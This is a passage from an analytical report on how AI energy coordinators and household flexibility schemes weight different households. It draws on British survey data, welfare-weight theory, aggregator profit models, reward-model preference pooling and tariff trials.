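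Flexibility depends on free time as well as wealth. A well-paid parent may own a large battery but have no free time between five and eight in the evening, while a pensioner with little money may be free all day. People with neither equipment nor free time are in the hardest position, because they can provide flexibility only by renegotiating their routines with the people who keep those routines fixed.

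The evidence that Libertson reviews in his 2024 thesis supports parts of this. Two British pilots took place in low-income areas, but one gave participants equipment and the other relied mainly on what they did themselves. The equipment cost more at the start but protected participants from the discomfort and financial risk that the cheaper pilot exposed them to. Since both groups had low incomes, equipment probably explains more of the difference in comfort than income does. Another study found that larger households were more willing to be flexible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that living with other people limits a household's flexibility, although a household may be willing to shift without being able to.

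Libertson also discusses research by Johnson on how the work of being flexible can fall on women. A household's meter can't show this, because it records one total for everyone in the home.

### How households drop out of the data

A coordinator needs frequent readings, which come from smart meters in *smart mode*, meaning they send readings to the supplier automatically. At the end of 2025, large suppliers in Great Britain had 29.6 million household electricity meters, according to figures in pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026). Only 20.6 million, or 70 per cent, were smart meters in smart mode. Software that relies on these readings had none from the other nine million or so homes.

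Some of these homes have a smart meter that doesn't work properly. DESNZ's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of large suppliers' smart meters, for gas and electricity together, were in smart mode. Ofgem's *Smart meter performance* gives June 2026 rates of 98.1 per cent for the supplier E and 91.3 per cent for Octopus, so a household's chance of appearing in the data depends partly on its supplier.

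The best British source for the later steps is the Flexibility and Net Zero Survey by the energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), which questioned 4,385 people in June 2025. Income and tenure make little difference to who has a smart meter. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents said they had one, compared with 71 per cent of homeowners. Sixteen per cent would not consider getting one, compared with 18 per cent of households with incomes below £26,000. Age mattered slightly more, as 22 per cent of people aged 75 and over would not consider one.

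*Household Energy Flexibility*, a 2026 paper by Edgar for the consumer group Which?, describes households that use a lot of electricity and could shift some of it, but struggle to join a flexible tariff because they pay in advance or lack a working smart meter. But the innovation foundation Nesta found that customers with smart prepayment meters did respond to early rounds of the Demand Flexibility Service and gained from it, although the rewards were small compared with their annual bills.

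Renting limits what people can install. When Ofgem asked people how likely they were to get a heat pump, 44 per cent of private renters and 38 per cent of council renters said the decision was not theirs, compared with 13 per cent of all those without a heat pump. The survey also found that 82 per cent of households had no heat pump, electric car, solar panels or home battery.

| Group | Homes with an electric car, solar panels, a home battery or a heat pump (%) |
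|---|---|
| All households | 18 |
| Income of £52,000 to £99,999 | 21 |
| Income of £100,000 or more | 30 |
| Owner-occupiers | 20 |
| Renters | 9 |
| Urban | 15 |
| Rural | 28 |

Electric cars are more concentrated than the group as a whole: 21 per cent of households with incomes of £100,000 or more had one, compared with 8 per cent of all households. (People may have over-reported. Three per cent said they had a heat pump, about twice the official figure for England and Wales.)

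Many people without expensive equipment have a washing machine that can start later, but they may not know it. Among washing machine users, 37 per cent said theirs had no delay function, rising to 47 per cent in the lowest income band and 62 per cent among people Ofgem classed as digitally excluded. Ofgem suspects that many of these machines do have the function. If so, low digital confidence keeps people from using machines they already own to shift when they use electricity.

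Finally, a household has to sign up. Only 16 per cent of respondents were on a time-of-use tariff they could identify, and another 16 per cent thought their price varied but couldn't name the tariff. Among people unlikely to switch to a time-of-use tariff, 27 per cent said savings weren't guaranteed, 21 per cent said they didn't know enough about such tariffs and 17 per cent said they didn't trust their supplier to charge a fair price.

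Handing over control is even less popular. Sixteen per cent would be comfortable with a company deciding when their heating switches on and off within limits they had set, and 72 per cent would be uncomfortable. Among electric car owners, 55 per cent would be comfortable with a company managing their charging, but only 2 per cent said that one did. So even among the best-equipped homes, an aggregator's records cover a small and probably unusual group.

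Multiplying these percentages would not give the number of homes that remain, because the same households often face several obstacles at once. Ofgem's attempt to link survey answers to meter readings shows roughly how quickly the numbers fall.

| Stage | People | Share of those surveyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 4,385 | 100 |
| Reported having a smart meter | 3,042 | 69 |
| Agreed to share its data | 1,558 | 36 |
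| Verified their address | 1,133 | 26 |
| Had readings linked to their answers | 1,085 | 25 |
| Had readings good enough to analyse | 733 | 17 |

Each person who agreed received £10 in credit, and all of them already belonged to a survey panel, so the general public might be harder to recruit. Much of the difficulty came from having to prove that they lived at the address. People had to copy a 16-character code from the display in their home, and only 291 managed it during the survey. Ofgem's contractor then posted letters to 1,080 people who had not managed it, and 842 of them completed the process.

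Ofgem found that the people who remained in the linked group after others dropped out were broadly representative. Men were slightly overrepresented, and the share of lower-income households was four percentage points too low. Aggregators start from whoever signs up rather than from a random sample like Ofgem's, so they could not count on the same result.

### How much each household could shift

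Ofgem used the 733 homes to estimate how much electricity people could still move out of peak hours, which it defined as 8 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 10 in the evening. For electric cars, heat pumps and washing machines, it calculated

shiftable energy = yearly use × share used at peak × share the household says it could move

A household might use 200 kWh a year for laundry, half of it at peak, and say it could move half of that peak use. Its shiftable energy would be 50 kWh a year. Ofgem then ranked the households by a score weighted 75 per cent on this estimate and 25 per cent on metered peak consumption, and divided them into four equal groups.

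The top quarter of homes could shift an average of 243 kWh a year, the next quarter 67, the third 21 and the bottom 3. The top quarter accounts for about 73 per cent of the total. Twenty per cent of homes in the top quarter had an electric car, compared with 6 per cent in the bottom quarter. People in the bottom quarter were also more likely to rent and to have low incomes. Ofgem did not test these differences for statistical significance.

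Edgar calculated from the survey's results that the most flexible households can shift around 10 per cent of their electricity use, while a quarter of households can shift only 0.1 per cent on average. That 0.1 per cent is 3 kWh a year, which Ofgem equates to one or two loads of laundry.

These figures measure only what people could add to what they already do. In the bottom quarter, 48 per cent of households already did their laundry only at off-peak times, more than twice the national share. A home that always washes at night and a home with no washing machine can both score zero. Among electric car owners, 63 per cent said they charged only off-peak, so the typical electric car adds nothing to the estimate. The Which? comparison therefore shows how unequal the remaining potential is, but not who contributes most today.

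The estimate also covers only three kinds of equipment. It leaves out home batteries, so it probably understates what some of the best-equipped homes could do. It also leaves out portable electric heaters, which nearly a quarter of households use. The tenant would therefore score close to zero for heating, although the software on the street took 1.6 kW from the tenant's heater.

Ofgem also warns that people may not do what they say they would in surveys. Forty per cent of washing machine users said they ran theirs at peak times but could move more than a quarter of the loads, while only 21 per cent already washed entirely off-peak. The size of the reward hardly seemed to matter. Of those who washed at peak times, 81 per cent said they would shift for a saving of £10.40 a year, and 85 per cent said they would do so to relieve the grid, with no saving mentioned. If those answers are honest,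 software that measures only responses to price would underestimate these households' willingness to shift.

### Where flexibility and income come apart

Scaled up to the whole country, shifting laundry would add 1,400 to 1,500 gigawatt-hours of flexibility a year, more than six times as much as today's electric cars. Washing machines are cheap, and 88 per cent of households have one. The people most willing and able to shift their washing include those aged 65 to 74 and those not working full time, who are not especially rich as a group.

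However, a coordinator can switch very little of this. Only 7 per cent of washing machine users could delay a wash through an app, while 55 per cent could do so with a button on the machine. When someone presses the button, the meter records slightly lower consumption at seven in the evening, but the software cannot identify the cause. The largest source of household flexibility in the survey is therefore one of the hardest to detect, while car charging, a much smaller source, produces far clearer data.

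Social housing is another exception. Fell notes that many developments have night storage heaters, so their tenants may have more technical flexibility than a high earner with a gas boiler. Whether they benefit depends on who controls the heaters and who receives the payment.

A coordinator that used income as a stand-in for flexibility would overlook the pensioner who can do laundry at noon and the council tenant with storage heaters, and would expect too much from the 70 per cent of households with incomes above £100,000 that have none of the four technologies.

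### Absent, unable or going without

A household whose preferences count for little may be absent from the data, present but unable to respond, or responding by going without. Each problem needs its own remedy.

The software has no readings from Number 4, so it must either leave the home out or assume that it resembles homes that do send readings. A working meter, a scheme open to prepayment customers or a simple survey would help. Policymakers can also overlook missing households. Edgar points out that the British government's latest update to its flexibility plan contains no measure of which types of household are taking part or how it affects them.

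If household number 4 gets a smart meter but still has nothing it can switch off or move to another time, it will send 48 readings a day, but none of them will change with the price. This household needs equipment, or protection from peak prices it can't avoid.

The tenant responds by going without heating. Paying more for each response would give the tenant more money but also lead to more cold evenings. Insulation, a heater that stores warmth or a minimum temperature would deal with the cause. Ofgem asked people how much they could shift and what stopped them, but not how much comfort they would lose, so its survey can't show how many are in this position. There is some evidence that the burden is unequal. In a British survey described in EDRC's *Making flexibility happen effectively and equitably*, lower-income households and those with children faced greater disruption when they changed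 their electricity use to suit the grid.

Misdiagnosing why a household doesn't respond can do harm. If an aggregator noticed that number 4 never responds and sent it a smart plug for its only heater, the household would start responding by sitting in the cold, and both enrolment and measured flexibility would rise.

Fell saw a similar danger in an idea Ofgem was considering in 2019, to reward homes for accepting a less constant supply above some "essential" level. A family with a battery could take the payment and notice nothing, while another could take the same payment and have to go without some electricity. Both would appear in the records as willing participants.

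## How a coordinator's objective gives some users more weight

Even with a complete and accurate record of what every household wants, a coordinator needs a rule for combining those wants, because there isn't enough power at six o'clock to charge every car and heat every room. The rule is an *objective*, a quantity that the software makes as large as it can. Few objectives state their weights explicitly, but each one determines how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

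### Weights in every rule

The simplest rule adds up how well off people are:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here *uᵢ* is person *i*'s wellbeing under a given decision, and *wᵢ* is their welfare weight. The coordinator picks the decision with the largest *W*. If the couple at number 2 have a weight of 2 and the tenant has a weight of 1, the tenant must gain more than two units to outweigh each unit the couple lose.

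The best-known argument for a sum of this kind comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate it for AI systems. Suppose that each person's choices under risk obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system's choices obey them too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system prefers it as well. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Roughly, unanimity means that the system can respond only to people's utilities. Because expected utility is linear in probabilities, the system has to combine those utilities in a linear way, which means adding them up with fixed weights. (People must also agree on how likely each outcome is.)

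The theorem does not determine the weights. A coordinator could give the family at number 1 a weight of 100 and the tenant a weight of 1, or weight them equally, and meet every condition either way. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing for a society in which they had an equal chance of being any member. If that chooser is neutral about risk, they will maximise average utility, which gives everyone the same weight.

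Amartya Sen objected that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. One difficulty is that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and so give no common unit for comparing two people's wellbeing. Multiplying the tenant's utility by ten and dividing the tenant's weight by ten leaves every decision unchanged, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit.

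Rules that don't look like sums also give people weights. For a small change, a person's weight is how much *W* rises per unit rise in that person's wellbeing. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) applies this idea to groups with different starting circumstances. If its rule is neutral about unequal opportunity, each group's weight equals its share of the population. The more the rule penalises unequal opportunity, the further apart the weights move. A rule that maximises the wellbeing of the worst-off person gives that person all the weight. A rule that multiplies everyone's gains together gives each person a weight proportional to one divided by their gain, so an extra pound for a home that gains £2 counts five times as much as an extra pound for a home that gains £10.

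A hard limit works like a weight so large that nothing can outweigh it. Chen and colleagues give the example of Tesla's virtual power plant, whose members set a minimum charge below which the company will not drain their batteries. The tenant's smart plug has no such setting, so no limit stops the coordinator from trading away the tenant's warmth for other goals.

### Maximising willingness to pay

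Wellbeing is hard to measure and money is easy to measure, so a natural objective is total willingness to pay. Each person will pay up to v/λ, where λ is their marginal utility of money. Adding this up across people gives

total willingness to pay = Σ vᵢ/λᵢ = Σ (1/λᵢ)vᵢ

This is *W* with wᵢ = 1/λᵢ. Counting every pound equally gives more weight to people for whom a pound is worth less. If λᵢ is inversely proportional to income, each person's weight is proportional to their income.

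Suppose a coordinator has one spare hour of heating to give to either household A, with an income of £60,000, or household B, with an income of £20,000. B wants the hour twice as much as A does.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Wellbeing from the hour (v) | 5 | 10 |
| Wellbeing from one more pound (λ) | 1.67 | 5 |
| Willingness to pay (v/λ) | £3 | £2 |

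The values of λ are one divided by income, multiplied by 100,000 to avoid tiny numbers. With equal weights, B gets the hour, but a coordinator that maximises willingness to pay gives it to A. Under that rule, B would have to want the hour more than three times as much as A to get it.

B's disadvantage adds up over many such hours. Suppose how much each household wants heating varies at random between 0 and 10 from hour to hour, and the two want it equally on average. Under the willingness-to-pay rule, A wins five hours in every six. Compared with giving each hour to whichever household wants it more, the rule gives B only a third of the wellbeing and lowers the two households' total by 11 per cent. The total is still 19 per cent higher than if a coin toss decided each hour, because each household will pay more when it wants the heat more. But B would get more than twice as much wellbeing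 from the coin toss.

Economists call these *Negishi weights*, after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of utilities. The right weight for each person is one divided by their marginal utility of consumption. Nobody in the market has to know or intend these weights. *Yquilibrium* (2023) starts from prices and derives a matching result, that market-clearing prices solve a welfare problem in which each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income.

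Climate economics shows how much such weights can matter. Several widely used models of the world economy and climate use Negishi weights, partly because they stop the model from recommending large transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights amount to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights to roughly "one person, one vote", as Lang (2025) puts it in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*. In his simulations, switching to equal weights raises the optimal worldwide carbon price for 2025 by about 15 per cent. If the price may differ between regions, the switch cuts total emissions by 21 per cent.

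Africa accounts for most of the rise in the worldwide price. It is the poorest region in the model, with the highest damage from each extra tonne of carbon and the fastest population growth. Giving Africa a low weight therefore gives much of the harm a low weight. Lang shows that the difference could reverse if poor regions suffered less from warming, or if a higher carbon price led them to cut emissions by more. Similarly, income-based weights on a street would do most damage where the poorest homes were also the coldest.

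The economist William Nordhaus, who built the model Lang uses, has defended the weights as a way to simulate markets. In his view, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" if the starting distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable. That defence works better for a forecast than for a coordinator, which uses the result to decide whose heater to turn down.

The case for maximising willingness to pay is stronger when the winner compensates the loser. Suppose household B starts with the right to the heating hour and sells it to A for £2.50. A gets something worth £3 to it, and B gives up something worth £2 to it, so both are better off than if B had used the heating. But if the coordinator sends the heat to A, or sells it to A and keeps the money, B gets nothing. Lang makes the general point about *Pareto efficiency*, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If people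 can transfer money without restriction, an outcome must maximise total money to be efficient. If they cannot, an outcome that does so is only one of many efficient outcomes, and giving the hour to B is another.

On the invented street, the tenant does receive £3.20 for the cold room. The trade resembles B's sale of the hour, as long as the tenant was free to refuse.

### Maximising profit

Most aggregators are companies, and a company's objective is usually profit. When Chen and colleagues apply their pricing model to two households, the aggregator's profit is

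Π = π(D₁ + D₂) − p₁D₁ − p₂D₂

where π is the price at which it resells the energy, and *D* and *p* are again the energy each household supplies and the price it receives. Since a household gains U = pD − C, its payment equals C + U. Substituting this gives

Π = π(D₁ + D₂) − (C₁ + C₂) − (U₁ + U₂)

A profit objective counts any household's gain as a loss, whether or not the home is flexible, because every penny a household earns above its cost is a penny less for the aggregator. Flexible homes still gain because the aggregator offers each home a single price for all its units. That price has to cover the last unit, which is the most expensive, so the home earns a surplus on all the earlier ones.

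To see how large the surplus is, Chen and colleagues give each household a capacity *K*, the most energy it could supply, and this cost:

C(D) = ½aD² + (b − aK)D

The first unit costs b − aK, which is lower for a household with a larger capacity, and each further unit costs *a* more than the one before. A household that responds optimally to its price gains ½aD², so one that supplies twice as much gains four times as much.

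Now suppose that the aggregator can resell only a fixed total *S*, as it does when a network operator asks for a set reduction. The split that maximises profit is

D₁ = S/2 − (K₂ − K₁)/4 and D₂ = S/2 + (K₂ − K₁)/4

provided that the less flexible home, number 1 in this notation, ends up neither at zero nor at its full capacity. The table applies this to a total of 6 kWh that the aggregator resells at 13p per kWh, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 12. Each pair of figures gives the less flexible home first.

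| Capacities (kWh) | Energy supplied (kWh) | Price received (p per kWh) | Household gains (p) | Total household gain (p) | Aggregator's profit (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 4 | 10 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 and 10 | 1 and 5 | 11 and 7 | 0.5 and 12.5 | 13 | 32 |

These figures illustrate Chen and colleagues' first theorem. The less flexible household always supplies less. When the fixed total limits sales, a wider capacity gap raises both total household gains and the sum of those gains and profit. But the wider gap lowers what they call consumer Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the households' gains, which rises and falls with the product of those gains. In the table, that product falls from 20.25 to 16 and then to 6.25.

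The less flexible home receives the higher price per unit because the aggregator has to pay more to get anything from it. A regulator who looked only at prices might think the aggregator was treating this home generously.

Whether the total rises depends on how the gains are weighted. Chen and colleagues measure gains in money, so adding them up gives each household a weight of 1/λ. If a penny is worth three times as much to the less flexible household, the totals in wellbeing for the three rows are 18, 14 and 14, so inequality in capacity has made the two households worse off overall. Nash welfare avoids this problem because multiplying one household's gain by three triples the product in every row, which leaves the ranking of the rows unchanged. A coordinator could therefore use Nash welfare without knowing anyone's λ.

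The model makes some strong assumptions. The aggregator knows exactly how each household will respond to any price, whereas a real one has to estimate this from records that are thin for some homes. The model also assumes that capacity lowers the cost of supplying each unit. Chen and colleagues present this as a choice that captures one important class of customers, and they cite evidence that customers with more capacity tend to have higher incomes. Nobody in the model can lose by taking part, since a household can always supply nothing. The inequality is in how a new benefit gets divided. (Chen and colleagues also test several fairness rules that would change the division.)

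When the aggregator's sales have no fixed limit, one home's capacity doesn't affect how much another home supplies. Households therefore compete for a place in the scheme only when they offer more flexibility than the aggregator can sell.

### Flexibility and gains at a single price

The less flexible home does badly in that model despite its higher price, so different prices are not the cause. A simpler case with a single price makes this easier to see. Let supplying *D* units cost a household D²/(2β), where β (beta) measures its flexibility. One more unit then costs D/β. The household supplies energy until this equals the price, so

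supply = βp

gain = p × βp − (βp)²/(2β) = βp²/2

Everyone receives the same price, and gains are proportional to flexibility (β). A household with ten times the β supplies and gains ten times as much.

In this case, a profit-maximising aggregator would choose equal prices even if it could set a different price for each home. It would maximise (π − p)βp for each home, and the best price is π/2 whatever β is, but equal prices do not equalise gains.

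β hides the same mixture of want and means as willingness to pay. If supplying *D* units lowers a household's wellbeing by kD²/2, the cost in pounds is kD²/(2λ), which makes β equal to λ/k. A household can be flexible because supplying energy hardly bothers it (a low *k*) or because it needs the money (a high λ).

Suppose the family at number 1 has a *k* of 1, because it owns a battery and a car, and a λ of 1. The tenant has a *k* of 30 and a λ of 3. The family's β is then 1 and the tenant's is 0.1, so the family earns ten times as much. Without its equipment, the family would also have a *k* of 30, and its β would fall to about 0.03, a third of the tenant's. Poverty makes the tenant more flexible than a richer household with the same equipment, but the family's battery and car more than offset this difference.

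The gap is smaller in wellbeing than in money because each pound is worth three times as much to the tenant as to the family. The family's gain in wellbeing is still 3.3 times the tenant's, though the tenant does benefit slightly from the trade.

### Learning the objective from pooled comparisons

An objective can also come from training. A language model that acts as an aggregator's agent, like the one El Makroum and colleagues built, may already have learned which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two outputs a person will choose. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality, so the chance that someone prefers output *a* to output *b* is

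P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where *r* is the score the reward model gives each output. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Every comparison adds one term of equal size to the calculation, so a person who supplies 100 comparisons has ten times the influence of a person who supplies ten.

Suppose a coordinator's developers ask ten homes to compare turning down heaters with delaying car charging as ways to meet an evening cut in electricity use. Five homes have cars and prefer to turn down heaters. The other five have no car and prefer to delay charging. The car owners use the company's app often and make 16 comparisons each, while the others make four each. Of the 100 comparisons, 80 favour turning down heaters, so the reward model learns to favour that option even though the homes are evenly divided.

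Equal numbers of comparisons would produce a tie. But a tie would still be wrong if delayed charging lowered each car owner's wellbeing by one unit and a cold evening lowered each other resident's by ten. Turning down heaters would then lower total wellbeing across the ten homes by 50 units, while delaying charging would lower it by only 5. The comparisons record which option each person prefers, but not how strongly.

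*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what such training does when it pools feedback from different people. It opens with the example of a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. The paper calls the students' incomes *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data the model learns from.

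They proved that, with unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common, the learned scores rank options in the same order as a *Borda count*. In this voting rule, an option earns a point from each voter for every other option that voter ranks below it. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore affect which one wins. Suppose five people choose between turning down heaters and delaying car charging by one hour. Three prefer turning down heaters and two prefer the delay, so turning down heaters wins. Delays of two and three hours are then added to the list.

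| Option | Three car owners' ranking | Two tenants' ranking | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down heaters | 1st (3 points each) | 4th (0 points each) | 9 |
| Delay charging by one hour | 2nd (2 points each) | 1st (3 points each) | 12 |
| Delay charging by two hours | 3rd (1 point each) | 2nd (2 points each) | 7 |
| Delay charging by three hours | 4th (0 points each) | 3rd (1 point each) | 2 |

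The one-hour delay now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options. A developer who tested many ways of turning down heaters but only one way of delaying cars could shift the result the other way. The choice of test cases therefore affects how much weight each group's preferences get.

A Borda count does remove one source of unequal weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces each person's utility for an option with a percentile, the share of all the options that this person likes less. Everyone's scale then runs from 0 to 1, whatever their income. Household A's income gives it three times B's weight under a willingness-to-pay rule, but in a pooled reward model A counts for more only if people like A supply more of the comparisons. The percentiles also compress extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students in the example,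 but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average utility of each option, even with unlimited data. However, if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

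A developer can at least detect that the people in the data disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when raters had judged only helpfulness, and 77 per cent when they had judged only harmlessness. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the two sets of data were mixed without labels.

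Later work treats the choice of rule more openly as a question of social choice, the theory of how groups combine preferences. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that a pooled reward model doesn't recover a neutral human preference. Developers determine the rule through how they sample comparisons, what they assume about raters and which error they minimise. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, because it also learns from pooled comparisons. Rawat lists alternatives that make the rule explicit, including one that trains for the worst-off group.

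Some methods deliberately weight raters unequally to reduce noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's contribution by a reliability score, which falls if the person's answers change over time or with the wording of the question. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes ranking methods that estimate how erratic each rater is and give erratic raters less influence. This makes sense when raters are judging a fact and some are careless, but it is riskier when they are reporting what they want. A tenant might accept a cold evening the week before payday and refuse one the week after. Both answers are sincere, but a consistency score would reduce the tenant's weight because they differ.

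The weights do not always change the result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups often disagreed about individual answers, but their majority votes ranked the models in the same order. With ten models, the same kind of disagreement would change the order with a probability of 0.86. A coordinator choosing between two very different plans may reach the same decision whoever supplied its training data, but the source of the data is more likely to matter when it ranks dozens of similar plans every evening.

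### Companies that value users unequally

A company may also care more about some customers than others. Competition might limit the harm to neglected customers, because they can go elsewhere. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse when competition has this effect.

In one model, several AI providers each commit to a way of talking to users, and each user then picks a provider, asks for information and acts on it. Each provider has its own aims, such as selling a drug, and weights users by how much their actions matter to it. Each user's goals must be close to some mixture of what the different providers want from that user, but no single provider has to share those goals.

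If providers can treat each user separately, every user ends up almost as well off as with a perfectly aligned provider. The reasoning is that if one user were doing badly, some provider could profit by making that user a better offer without changing anything for the others. In the simplest case, where one provider's aims matter for the user, the user's shortfall is at most

2e₁ + 2e₂(m/g)

Here *g* is the weight the provider gives the user, and *m* is how strongly the user's goals depend on that provider's aims. The errors e₁ and e₂ measure how far users' and providers' real goals differ from the model's assumptions.

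If both errors are zero, the guarantee is equally strong for a favoured user and a barely noticed one, as long as *g* is above zero. With small errors the weight starts to matter. Let e₁ be 0, e₂ be 0.01 and *m* be 1, on a scale where wellbeing runs from 0 to 1. A user with a weight of 0.5 can fall short by at most 0.04. For a user with a weight of 0.02 the limit is 1, which is no protection at all. (This is the worst that the theorem allows, and the actual shortfall could be smaller.)

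Competition between AI providers can fail every user when providers can't personalise their service. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users who want exactly the same information. Each provider wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Because each provider must give both users the same service, neither provider reveals anything, and both users get almost nothing even though the systems could have answered them perfectly.

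They also tested how well their assumptions fit real opinions, treating demographic groups from an American survey as the users and existing language models as the providers. Mixtures of models approximated most groups' views well, and adding models improved the fit, but some groups remained harder to match.

The result is less reassuring for a household energy coordinator than for a chat assistant. A provider can inform one user without taking information away from another, but a coordinator that spares the tenant's heater has to get 1.6 kW from somewhere else. The guarantee also compares each user's outcome with what a perfect provider could achieve for that user using only the information that all the relevant providers share. If one supplier holds the only record of the tenant's overrides and heating use, its rivals know too little to make the tenant a better offer.

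## Who gains, who pays and how the gap changes over time

In theory, flexible homes get most of the gains under the usual objectives. Measured results are more mixed, and the largest studies tested prices that vary by the hour, without software that controls people's equipment.

### Bills under time-varying prices

Since 2015 Spain's default household tariff has followed the hourly wholesale price, an arrangement called real-time pricing. In *The Distributional Impacts of Time-Varying Electricity Pricing*, Reguant, Fabra and Wang (2025) calculated what 1.3 million Spanish households would have paid for the electricity they used in 2016 and early 2017 under a flat price, a real-time price and a time-of-use price with fixed peak and off-peak rates. Each tariff raises the same total revenue, so savings for some households mean higher bills for others.

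The researchers had no income data for individual households, so they sorted homes into types by consumption pattern and contracted power. They then found the mix of incomes for each type that best reproduced the known incomes in every postcode.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill, flat price | €48.4 | €60.6 |
| Monthly bill, real-time price | €48.4 | €60.6 |
| Monthly bill, time-of-use price | €47.8 | €61.5 |
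| Households that pay more under real-time than flat prices | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Households that pay more under time-of-use than flat prices | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Bill volatility, flat price | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Bill volatility, real-time price | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Bill volatility, time-of-use price | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Time-of-use pricing helps poorer households because they use a smaller share of their electricity at peak hours. Real-time pricing gives them the same advantage within each month, but that advantage disappears over the full year because wholesale prices are highest in winter and poorer households are more likely to heat with electricity. Twenty-seven per cent of the poorest fifth do so, compared with 12 per cent of the richest. The data do not include December, so the extra winter cost to poorer households may be larger than measured. An earlier version of the study, from 2022, found real-time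 pricing regressive.

Volatility here is the typical swing in a household's monthly bill divided by its average bill. Real-time prices raise volatility slightly more for the richest fifth, but the poorest fifth still have the most volatile bills and probably the least savings to cover a high January bill.

These calculations assume that nobody changes their consumption in response to the tariff. That seems reasonable for Spain at the time, since Fabra, Rapson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing*, found no difference in behaviour between households on real-time prices and other households. The assumption may not hold once software responds to prices on people's behalf. The poorest fifth gain from time-of-use prices only because richer homes use so much electricity at peak, and a richer home with an electric car and a battery could move much of that use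 to the night.

### Health and comfort

A utility in the hot southwestern United States randomly assigned households to one of two time-of-use tariffs or to its existing flat rate for a summer. White and Sintov analysed 7,487 of these households in *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups*. No AI coordinated the households, so people had to respond to the tariffs themselves.

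The new tariffs raised bills for everyone, but most for households with elderly or disabled people. According to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users*, these households were less likely to cut their peak use or their air conditioning. Low-income households had smaller increases than better-off ones, which fits the Spanish result. In both countries, a household's need for heating or cooling predicted its losses better than its income did.

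A coordinator that judged the new tariffs only by peak demand and bills would have counted Hispanic households as a success. Their bills also rose less, but on the new tariffs they more often reported seeking medical attention for heat-related conditions. Disabled people had both larger bills and worse health. *Thinking about electricity systems for the future*, an author's account of the study, suggests that attempts to keep bills down may have damaged people's health.

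The health results are self-reported and cover only one summer. According to RenewEconomy, people with disabilities or low incomes reported more discomfort under every tariff, including the flat rate, so some of the discomfort was unrelated to the new prices.

### Rewards for cutting demand

In the first winter of Britain's Demand Flexibility Service, 2022 to 2023, 1.6 million households and businesses earned rewards for cutting their electricity use by a total of 3,300 megawatt-hours over 22 events, according to NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service*. That is about 2 kilowatt-hours per participant. Participants received requests and decided for themselves what to turn off, so the service was not an AI coordinator either.

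NESO commissioned an evaluation that used meter readings from about 139,000 of these households, and a separate survey received 23,717 responses. Both cover only people who had opted in, and some providers never sent their customers the survey. The results are therefore better evidence of how volunteers behave than of how the service affected rich and poor people across the country.

EDF R&D UK's *FLASH* (2025) covers five British trials that the energy company EDF and its partners ran in 2024 and 2025. Software controlled the equipment in four of them, and the other relied on manual responses. Each trial assigned homes to the new offer or a comparison group, randomly in all but the last.

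| Trial | What software controlled | Homes with the offer / comparison | Measured effect of the offer | Modelled effect on national costs if many homes joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the Peak+ | Nothing | 673 / 508 | Free electricity as a reward produced hardly any further cut at peak | £1.7 million higher |
| EV OptiCharge | Car charging | 121 / 83 | No significant change in peak use; lower costs | Between £2.4 million lower and £195 million higher, plus £312 million of investment in the worse case |
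| HeatSmart | Heat pumps | 14 / 17 | Lower costs | Up to £391 million higher |
| Sunshine Saver | Batteries in social housing | 23 / 13 | About 0.2 kWh less per half hour at peak | Investment up to £209 million lower, wholesale costs up to £11 million higher |
| GoElectricFlex | Cars that can power the home | 10 / 10 | Lower peak use | £18 million lower |

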